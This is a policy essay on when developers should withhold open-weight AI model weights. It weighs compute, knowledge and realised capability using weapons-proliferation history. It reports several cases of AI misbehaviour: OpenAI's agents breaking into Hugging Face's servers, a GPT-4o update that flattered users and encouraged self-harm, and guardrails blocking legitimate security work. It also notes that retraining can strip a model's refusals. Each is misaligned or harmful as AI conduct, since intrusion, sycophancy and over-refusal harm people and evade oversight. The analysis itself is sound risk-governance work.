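# Setting open-weight release thresholds for AI models: knowledge, compute or realised capability

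## What an open-weight threshold decides

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all released open-weight models, often without the training data. An open-weight release threshold is a rule about when a developer should withhold the weights. It specifies what to measure, a threshold value, and what happens to the release when a model reaches that value.

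Open-weight release thresholds exist because some abilities of general-purpose models, such as those in biology or computer security, help attackers as well as defenders, and because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The people who set these thresholds disagree about what to measure. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train the model, the knowledge it contains, and what people or software agents manage to do with it.

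### What a download hands over

Most people use language models as a hosted service, either through a web page or through software that sends requests to an API (an interface for programs). The model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can check who its customers are and screen what goes in and what comes out. It can also limit or block an account at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could spot them partly because it runs the service, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

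Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's involvement. The filters around a hosted model are mostly separate programs, so they are not part of the weights, and if the developer releases some alongside, whoever runs the model can leave them switched off. The model keeps its own training to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. The developer also has no record of what anyone asks the model.

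A developer that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw them if a problem is found later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written, because a corrected version would reach only the people who chose to install it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and although the model was eventually pulled, copies still circulate.

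Not everyone who may download a model's weights can afford to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. These cost roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in total, excluding the servers around them. At the original two bytes per weight, the model needs eleven processors, or twelve (about $300,000) to handle the longest inputs it accepts. Renting has a lower upfront cost, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. But only people with money or institutional backing have full freedom to run and alter the largest models.

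It is less clear how reassuring this is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It agrees that the cost of serving and retraining the largest models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, but adds that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, so that ordinary users can use the modified model without that team's skill.

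Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer who wrongly waits loses some months of benefit and can then publish. If a published model is later found to be too dangerous, all that remains is the slower work of strengthening defences elsewhere. A release threshold therefore works only if the developer applies it before uploading the weights.

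Hosted models can still be misused. Users trick them into answering harmful requests, and some hosted services sell retraining that also weakens the safeguards. But unlike with open weights, the host can notice misuse and respond.

### What a refusal to release costs

Open weights are quite valuable, so the argument above does not settle the matter. One of the clearest recent examples of their value comes from security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models' guardrails misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. A filter on somebody else's server has trouble distinguishing someone analysing an attack from someone preparing one.

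Outside scrutiny depends on weights as well. Some research into how a model arrives at its answers needs direct access to its internal numbers, which an API does not normally provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Auditors can also check a developer's claims against the model itself. (They cannot repeat the training from weights alone; that would take the data and training code.)

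Open weights also help with privacy, because an organisation whose records may not leave the building can run a downloaded model inside it, even without an internet connection. Solaiman and colleagues add that a local copy stays the same. A hosted model can change without notice, which is an annoyance for a business and a serious problem for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment. People can also adapt a local copy to a language or a trade that the developer had no commercial reason to serve.

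Competition is the remaining large benefit. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper rivals that customers can host themselves. In the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues collected, a million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word) cost $1.10 from DeepSeek v3 and $15 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Openness is surely not the whole reason for that gap, but when the weights are public, any company with the hardware can offer the same model and undercut the developer.

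A partial release preserves only some of these benefits. A developer can keep much of the scrutiny by giving vetted auditors and researchers deep access without publishing the weights. But while the weights stay on its servers, it cannot offer offline use, a version that never changes or freedom from its pricing. Anyone setting a threshold should know which benefits a restriction would remove. The restriction should also affect few models. Tse and colleagues, for example, limit their framework to open models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier.

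### Quantity, value and consequence

A threshold rule might read: "If novices using the model complete a supervised laboratory exercise at least ten percentage points more often than novices using internet search, the developer offers the model only as a hosted service." The quantity is the difference in success rates, the value is ten percentage points, and the consequence is hosting without download. The quantity deserves at least as much attention as the value, which debates tend to focus on because it is a number people can negotiate. A badly chosen quantity will miss dangerous models wherever the value is set.

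Crossing a threshold can lead to a staged or restricted release instead of a flat ban. *Beyond the binary*, a CFG report, proposes replacing the choice between "open" and "closed" with tiers of release that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues use three zones: developers release green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

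Where a threshold is set should depend on how severe the consequence of crossing it is. A threshold that triggers another month of testing can be set low, because a false alarm delays release by a month, but one that permanently blocks release needs stronger evidence.

The threshold value should also be lower for open weights than for a hosted version of the same model. Tse and colleagues give two reasons. The developer loses its controls, and a single upload reaches casual users, skilled programmers, professional teams and well-funded organisations at once, with no way to exclude any of them. This allowance is usually called a safety margin, meaning the distance between a model's measured capability and the level the rule-setter considers unacceptable.

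At present, mostly developers set open-weight release thresholds. A developer can run any test it likes on its model before release, but it has a commercial interest in the result, and its rule binds nobody else. A legislature can bind every company in its territory, but it has to write the rule for models that do not exist yet, in terms that a regulator can verify. That pushes lawmakers towards things they can count. Crossing a legal threshold may also trigger duties rather than a bar on release. Under the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe them, developers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents.

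Standards bodies have a less visible role. China's National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards, has called on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and specify prohibited uses. A body like this could also set a standard way to run a test. Without one, a developer's score of 60 per cent may not be comparable to a regulator's.

### Three quantities that can disagree

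Everyone would like to measure the risk of serious harm, but there is no way to do so directly. Knowledge, compute and realised capability are all proxies for it.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. A compute rule might require a government reviewer to assess every model above 10^25 FLOP before release. The developer can calculate this number from its hardware and running time, without testing the model.

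*Knowledge* here means explicit knowledge, meaning facts, designs and procedures that people can write down. One could test the model on an exam that working virologists wrote and set the threshold at the virologists' own average score.

*Realised capability* is what people or software agents demonstrably accomplish with the model in a realistic task. A trial might give half of a group of novices the model and the other half internet search, set everyone the same harmless laboratory exercise, and count how many in each half finish. The difference is the model's uplift, which always depends on what the model is compared with. Computer security tests may not need novices, since a software agent can attempt the task alone.

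Heron is a hypothetical model. A small company trained it cheaply, partly on the answers of a larger model.

| Quantity | Heron's result | Line in the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Release |
| Knowledge | 76% on the specialists' examination | 70%, the specialists' average | Withhold |
| Realised capability | 12 of 100 novices finish with Heron, 10 of 100 with internet search | A gain of 10 percentage points | Release |

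These measurements can all be correct. Heron can contain extensive knowledge despite using little training compute because it acquired much of the larger model's ability without repeating that model's training. That knowledge may still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may misjudge a good answer, and may lack tacit knowledge, the practised skill that written instructions do not fully convey.

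Which result to trust depends on whom the rule-setter is worried about. The trial on novices comes closest to measuring the risk from a lone amateur. It provides very little evidence about a trained team with a working laboratory, because written expertise may be exactly what such a team lacks.

Even for the amateur, the trial is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain is two percentage points, with a standard error of the square root of (0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or about 4.4 points. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −7 to +11, so the data are consistent with both no benefit and a gain above the ten-point threshold. The trial also measured Heron only as it performed on the day of the test. Better software for running it as an agent may arrive a year later, when the weights are already public.

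A compute rule can also stop a model that the examination would let through. This could happen if a developer used far more computation than Heron's did but first filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and the filtering worked. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

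### Why the choice presses now

Basing a release threshold on the wrong quantity did little harm while the best open models were plainly too weak to be dangerous, but that is changing. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its strongest open-weight model, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Even if Moonshot overstates its own product's abilities, open-weight models are getting close to the level at which closed developers rely on content filters and account enforcement, controls that a developer can't enforce once the weights are downloaded.

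Developers have started to set conditions on open-weight release. DeepSeek earlier declared that it released all its model weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. In December 2026 it made future releases of its most capable models conditional on a demonstrated safety margin, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The industry remains split. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July against prohibiting open weights, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed part of their case. There is little precedent for setting a threshold. Tse and colleagues observe that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", and for now they take the red lines for their own framework from a companion document written for frontier models in general.

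## Separate knowing how from being able to build

A threshold on what a model knows makes sense only if knowledge is what would-be attackers lack. Often they lack something else, such as material that nobody will sell them or a colleague who has done the work before. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to work out which steps between having an idea and causing harm the model would help with.

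### The stages between an idea and a harm

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, follows weapons of mass destruction from research through acquisition and production to weaponisation and delivery. The table outlines what each stage requires.

| Stage | Explicit knowledge | Tacit knowledge | Materials and equipment | Organisation |
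|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Published science | Judging which results to trust | Computers, a library | A few able people |
| Acquisition | What the project needs | Telling whether a substitute will do | The materials and machines themselves | Money, suppliers, secrecy |
| Production | Written protocols | Practised hands, adapting a protocol to a new site | A working laboratory or plant | Specialists who stay together for years |
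| Weaponisation and testing | Engineering data | Recognising why something failed | Test equipment and somewhere to use it | Coordination between different trades |
| Delivery | A plan | Experience of conditions outside the laboratory | A way to reach the target | People willing to carry it out |

A language model contributes most directly to the explicit-knowledge column and cannot supply materials such as plutonium. Bajema and Zarka's general rule is that today's AI tools directly affect only automated machines and things that people have turned into data. Biologists have already digitized pathogen genomes, for example, but most of the materials column is still physical. Specialists disagree about how much of the tacit column a model can put into words.

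### A bomb on paper

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). "Nth country" was then jargon for the next state to get the bomb.

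According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published the declassified records, David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the experiment, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything unclassified and have calculations done on the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took three.

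By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The device would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, later told Dobson that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. In a 1967 State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Robert Fulton warned colleagues that the results had serious implications for arms control.

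The design, however, was a small part of the cost, taking about three person-years of work. In an appendix to their report, the physicists estimated what their imaginary country would have to spend, and producing the plutonium was by far the largest item. The plant would cost about $60 million to build and another $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. The country would also need a factory to make the other parts.

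A public bomb design could not remove the need for fissile material because it only specifies how to arrange the material. Copying the drawings costs next to nothing, but every bomb built from them needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which somebody has to make in a large plant or steal. These plants are expensive and hard to hide, and governments guard their output. Some sixty years after the experiment, the National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

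Even the knowledge was harder to acquire than the phrase "open literature" suggests. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank didn't think so, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, an advantage the wartime designers at Los Alamos lacked.

A court faced a similar question in 1979, when the government sued to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that anyone who looked hard enough could already find the information. The government replied that the article also contained a core of material that nobody had published before. District Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages.

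Experts had told Warren that a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists, so he did not think the article would let an amateur build one. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He worried that a medium-sized country that had the industry could use the article to avoid dead ends. As an example, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left a simple point about chain reactions out of their equations, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

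He also weighed the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing a magazine is bad, but a later court can correct it, while a nuclear war can't be undone. Tse and colleagues argue in the same way for waiting before an open-weight release. The injunction achieved little. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

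Both episodes suggest that a design helps most where the means to build it already exist. A state with a reactor programme might have saved years by reading Dobson and Selden's report, but a terrorist cell with no access to plutonium would still have been unable to build a bomb. Selden thought a terrorist group could build one if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

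Nuclear weapons clearly support the view that knowledge is not enough, because building one also takes a material, such as plutonium, that is hard to get. Biological weapons have no equivalent barrier. Much of the equipment and many of the supplies are sold for ordinary research, so the argument is about whether people have the skill to use them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that threat assessments put far too much weight on written instructions. A scientist writing a protocol leaves out what she can't put into words and what she does without noticing. Her protocol also describes work done in her own laboratory, with its particular water, equipment and staff. Anyone who follows it elsewhere has to adapt it, which takes the skill that the text left out.

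Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, and the Soviet Union then ordered a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* lists Stepnogorsk among the leading sites of Biopreparat, the military-funded organisation behind much of the Soviet programme. The plant received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff still could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate case study of a former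 production site in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have personal skill, some of it unconscious, which others can learn only by working alongside them for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits that determine whether people learn from one another. Secret programmes are bad at this kind of learning because hiding the work means restricting who may talk to whom, a point she developed earlier in *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

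She doubts that AI changes much of this, because a beginner cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and even flawless instructions do not give someone the ability to build a weapon. She also objects that most assessments stop at the first stage, designing or obtaining an agent, even though an agent becomes a weapon only after production, stabilisation, testing and delivery.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had almost everything else. Abi Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that it had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and hurt nobody. Its strain was harmless, but the preparation and spraying also went wrong, so a dangerous strain would probably have failed too.

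There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, Stepnogorsk eventually made its weapon, so the missing skill delayed the Soviet Union by years but did not stop it. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge gives a nuclear programme more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait, but probably won't halt a determined one. Second, Stepnogorsk was trying to manufacture a military weapon at industrial scale. A group that wanted to kill fifty people, or to start an outbreak that would then spread by contagion, would need to master less.

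### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the tacit knowledge barrier, which has reassured AI companies, barely exists. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and show that someone can put each of them into words. If this holds, a model can supply those capabilities too.

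Brent and McKelvey's central case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives and built a working bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned largely from the internet. He bought what he needed, carried out difficult chemical syntheses and solved problems as they arose. They claim that the operations he described were easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also review past efforts to document step by step how researchers construct viruses.

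Brent and McKelvey then asked three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. They judged the guidance from all three accurate. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so if they are right, anyone with the hardware to run it has had this help for some time. Their June 2025 version went further than the final paper by conceding that it may already be too late for better tests to make a difference.

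The Breivik case is weaker support than it first appears. Breivik stresses in his notes that following instructions was not enough and that he had to choose between alternatives and keep troubleshooting. That sounds like tacit knowledge he acquired alone by trial and error. The case is therefore evidence against needing a teacher, but much weaker evidence against needing the skill. Chemistry also tolerates contamination better than biology does. Olvera points out that a contaminant at one part per million usually makes no difference to a chemical reaction, whereas a single stray bacterium can overrun a culture within hours.

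Both sides use the poliovirus example. Researchers at Stony Brook in New York first made the virus synthetically in 2002. Kathleen Vogel, also writing in the CIA journal, reports that people without the original team's know-how tried to repeat the experiment and failed, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials. The obstacle was one ingredient, which the original team had learned to tell was ready by eye and feel. Even specialists in poliovirus found that skill hard to acquire.

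Vogel cites failed attempts by real people, while Brent and McKelvey cite correct text. These don't strictly contradict each other, because a model could describe every step accurately and the reader could still ruin the ingredient. A better description, or a model that can comment on a photograph, might also have helped those attempts succeed.

### What each side would have to show

The disagreement is partly about a definition. Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that is hard to articulate, so anything a model puts into words is no longer tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this. She agrees that some know-how can become explicit, but denies that the rest, such as unconscious habits and knowledge spread across a team, is just a set of tips that nobody wrote down. It is more useful to ask what evidence would settle the disagreement than to argue over the word.

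Brent and McKelvey would have to show that untrained people guided by a model complete the physical work and notice their own mistakes. Grading the text of the guidance cannot show this, but laboratory trials with novices come much closer. Brent and McKelvey would also need evidence about the later stages, because their test case ends with a live virus in a laboratory, before it has hurt anyone.

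Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are historical, and nobody at Stepnogorsk or in Aum Shinrikyo had an AI model to consult. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told 80,000 Hours that some of the cult's publicly known mistakes are the kind that an AI could help with today. He also points to a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which models have beaten virologists, though he grants that it doesn't test physical skills such as handling a pipette. To keep her position, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have to show that novices still fail with a current model's help, and that they fail because they lack skills the model cannot convey. She should also say in advance what would count against her, because her theory can't be tested if every failure is taken as proof that tacit knowledge was missing and every success as proof that it was present but unnoticed.

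Skills can also turn into products, which complicates the distinction. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA. Early on, each laboratory relied on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Olvera expects automated laboratories to take over more skills in this way, but says that today's systems are built for particular projects and need experts to calibrate them for each new one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical of such forecasts because people have announced the de-skilling of biology with every new technology since the 1980s. Her scepticism is reasonable, but PCR shows that de-skilling does sometimes happen.

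Working scientists also disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA called its account slightly exaggerated, arguing that ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry cover most of the handling and that Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is worried about AI, acknowledged to the US standards agency NIST that practical skills such as growing cells remain a barrier even though the protocols are public.

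This evidence suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge leads to delays and failed attempts, and that a model can probably reduce both, though neither side has measured by how much. A release rule should not assume that the barrier is absolute, or treat an accurate answer about laboratory work as equivalent to doing the work.

### When the product is software

Computer attacks have a much shorter path from idea to harm. The attacker wants to make a program or a sequence of commands, and a language model can write both. By Bajema and Zarka's rule, AI should have its most direct effect in this field, because all of it is already digital. Knowing precisely how to exploit a flaw is nearly the same as having the exploit, since writing that knowledge down in full produces a working tool.

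Hacking also takes skill, but a model can practise it in a way that it cannot practise wet-lab work. A software agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries again within seconds. It needs no new materials, and no experienced colleague to explain why the last attempt failed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they ran the commands themselves rather than advising a human on what to type.

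CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes two common fears about open models: that malicious users might modify them to discover security flaws, or to instruct people in making chemical and biological weapons. In the first case the model finds the flaws itself, whereas in the second it teaches someone who still has to make the weapon. A test that is adequate for one of these dangers can be nearly useless for the other, even though people often list them together.

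Even a software attack takes more than knowledge. An attacker needs computing power to run the agent, a route to the target, and often someone who understands what is worth stealing or breaking once inside. Damage to a power station or a hospital also depends on physical equipment and on how quickly the staff respond. But none of these is as great a barrier as obtaining plutonium, and attackers can rent several of the things they need.

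### What the stages do to the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for a threshold. Suppose a small group has to get through four stages, one for each column of the earlier table. Its chance of success is 0.2 for the explicit knowledge, 0.1 for the skill, 0.1 for the materials and equipment, and 0.2 for holding the organisation together.

If the stages are independent, the chance of success is their product:

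0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

Now a model raises the knowledge stage from 0.2 to 0.9 and changes nothing else:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent.

The risk has risen to 4.5 times its earlier level but is still under a fifth of one per cent. Opponents of the release will quote the first figure and supporters will quote the second, and both are correct. The multiple is 0.9 divided by 0.2, so it stays the same however hard the other stages are.

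Alternatively, the overall chance of success can equal the chance of getting through the hardest stage. This happens when the stages are not independent because the same few groups are good at everything. Suppose the one group in ten that can do the hardest stage can also do all the others. The chance of success is then 10 per cent, the lowest of the four values, and it cannot be higher however the stages are related. Raising the value for knowledge to 0.9 has no effect, because any group that could get through the hardest stage already had the knowledge.

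The next table applies both models to the small group and to two other invented cases. Each set of four values gives knowledge, skill, materials and organisation in that order.

| Case | Values before | Values after | If the stages multiply | If the weakest stage governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, model adds knowledge | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.04% → 0.18% | 10% → 10% |
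| Small group, model adds knowledge and skill | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.04% → 1.62% | 10% → 10% |
| Well-equipped state, model adds knowledge | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 13% → 58% | 20% → 80% |
| Software attack, model adds knowledge and skill | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.6% → 66% | 10% → 90% |

The gap between the top two rows reflects the dispute over tacit knowledge. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the model leaves the small group's odds at 0.18 per cent. If Brent and McKelvey are right, it raises them to about 1.62 per cent, nine times as high. The third row is Warren's medium-sized country, which lacked only knowledge, so its odds improve greatly either way.

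Real groups presumably fall between the two models, since competence in one stage correlates imperfectly with competence in the others. The stages can also affect each other. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of exam questions on hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that equipment and supplies are the true bottleneck. It notes that some knowledge helps people get past that bottleneck, that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it anyway, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected damage even if the odds of success don't change. Restrictions on materials can also expose gaps in skill, because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes, export controls force secret programmes to combine ill-matched equipment from different suppliers.

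Repeated attempts also raise a group's chance of success. If a group has a one-in-ten chance of passing some stage and can make ten independent attempts, its chance of getting through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. This is Dennis's point about delay in another form. It matters particularly for open weights because nobody can withdraw the model's help between attempts. However, each attempt costs money and risks discovery, and a group that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from trying again.

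All the figures so far concern a single group, and the harm to the public also depends on how many groups try:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt.

If 100 groups each have a 0.04 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.04. Raising the chance to 0.18 per cent raises the expected number to 0.18. If the release also draws in 400 more groups with the same 0.18 per cent chance, the expected number becomes 0.9, more than twenty times the starting figure. Most people arguing about uplift would have noticed only the 4.5-fold increase in each group's chance. More attempts would raise the expected number even if the weakest stage determined each group's chance and the model did nothing to improve it.

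Open release could plausibly raise the number of attempts, because it removes the need for an account and the fear that someone is reading the conversation. Brent and McKelvey expect models to enlarge the pool of people who could carry out complicated biological work. But newcomers are probably worse placed to succeed than the people who would have tried anyway. If the extra 400 groups have a 0.01 chance of getting the materials instead of 0.1, they add only 0.07 expected successes. The number of attempts also depends on how many people want to cause harm. Bajema and Zarka insist that intent remains decisive, and Moulange agrees that few people want to cause mass death, though he warns against treating "few" as none. The number of attempts is the easiest term to leave out, because nobody has good public figures for it, but it is probably the term on which open release and hosting differ most.

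### Publishing methods and publishing weights

The distinction between knowledge and means applies to AI models themselves, and it is a reason not to treat an open-weight release like any other scientific publication.

A paper on how a developer trained a model gives readers explicit knowledge, but most of them can build very little with it. They are roughly where Dobson and Selden were in 1966, with a credible design and nothing to build it from. To produce the model, they would need data, engineers who know what to do when a training run goes wrong, and training compute, which is the equivalent of the plutonium plant. A few companies and governments have all of these, and a methods paper can help them considerably by sparing them the failed experiments. Warren feared that Morland's article would do the same for a country with the right industry.

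Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can skip the design, compute, data and engineering that went into building it, and needs only hardware to run it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because a bomb can't be copied the way a file can. If a developer describes its methods in detail but withholds the weights, most imitators still lack the means to build the model. Publishing the weights removes that barrier for everyone, even if the methods stay secret.

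But the finished product is an AI model, and someone who downloads it still has to take further steps to cause harm. For someone planning a biological attack, the download supplies the first column of the table, perhaps part of the second, and none of the third. For someone planning to break into a computer network, it may supply most of what they need. Training compute measures how much the developer spent to make the model, and so how much the release saves everyone else, but not how much more the people who download it would have to do before they could cause damage.

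## Screen models by training compute

Training compute is only an indirect guide to what people could do with a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls it "by far the most common metric" in existing AI policy for deciding which models to regulate, but advises against using it alone. Compute is easy to count but predicts harm poorly, so it is reasonable to use it alongside other measures.

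### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are roughly the same thing as weights. The active ones are those the model uses for a given token, and in many recent models they are a small part of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller items, such as the extra work of handling very long inputs.

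DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion weights in the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and wrongly puts the model above the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25.

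Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million processor-hours for the main training run on Nvidia H800 processors, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, they would have performed about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The formula implies that they ran at about a third of full speed, which is plausible for a training run of this size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

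Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

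Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights for this calculation, but they have to trust the developer for the number of training tokens.

### What the legal lines require

The EU uses two compute thresholds to classify models under its AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", a category for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.

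Developers of open-source models have fewer duties below the upper line. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they can't charge for it.

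A systemic-risk model loses this exemption. Its developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For an open-weight model, protection against theft matters mainly before release, because afterwards anyone can download the weights. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact warrant it.

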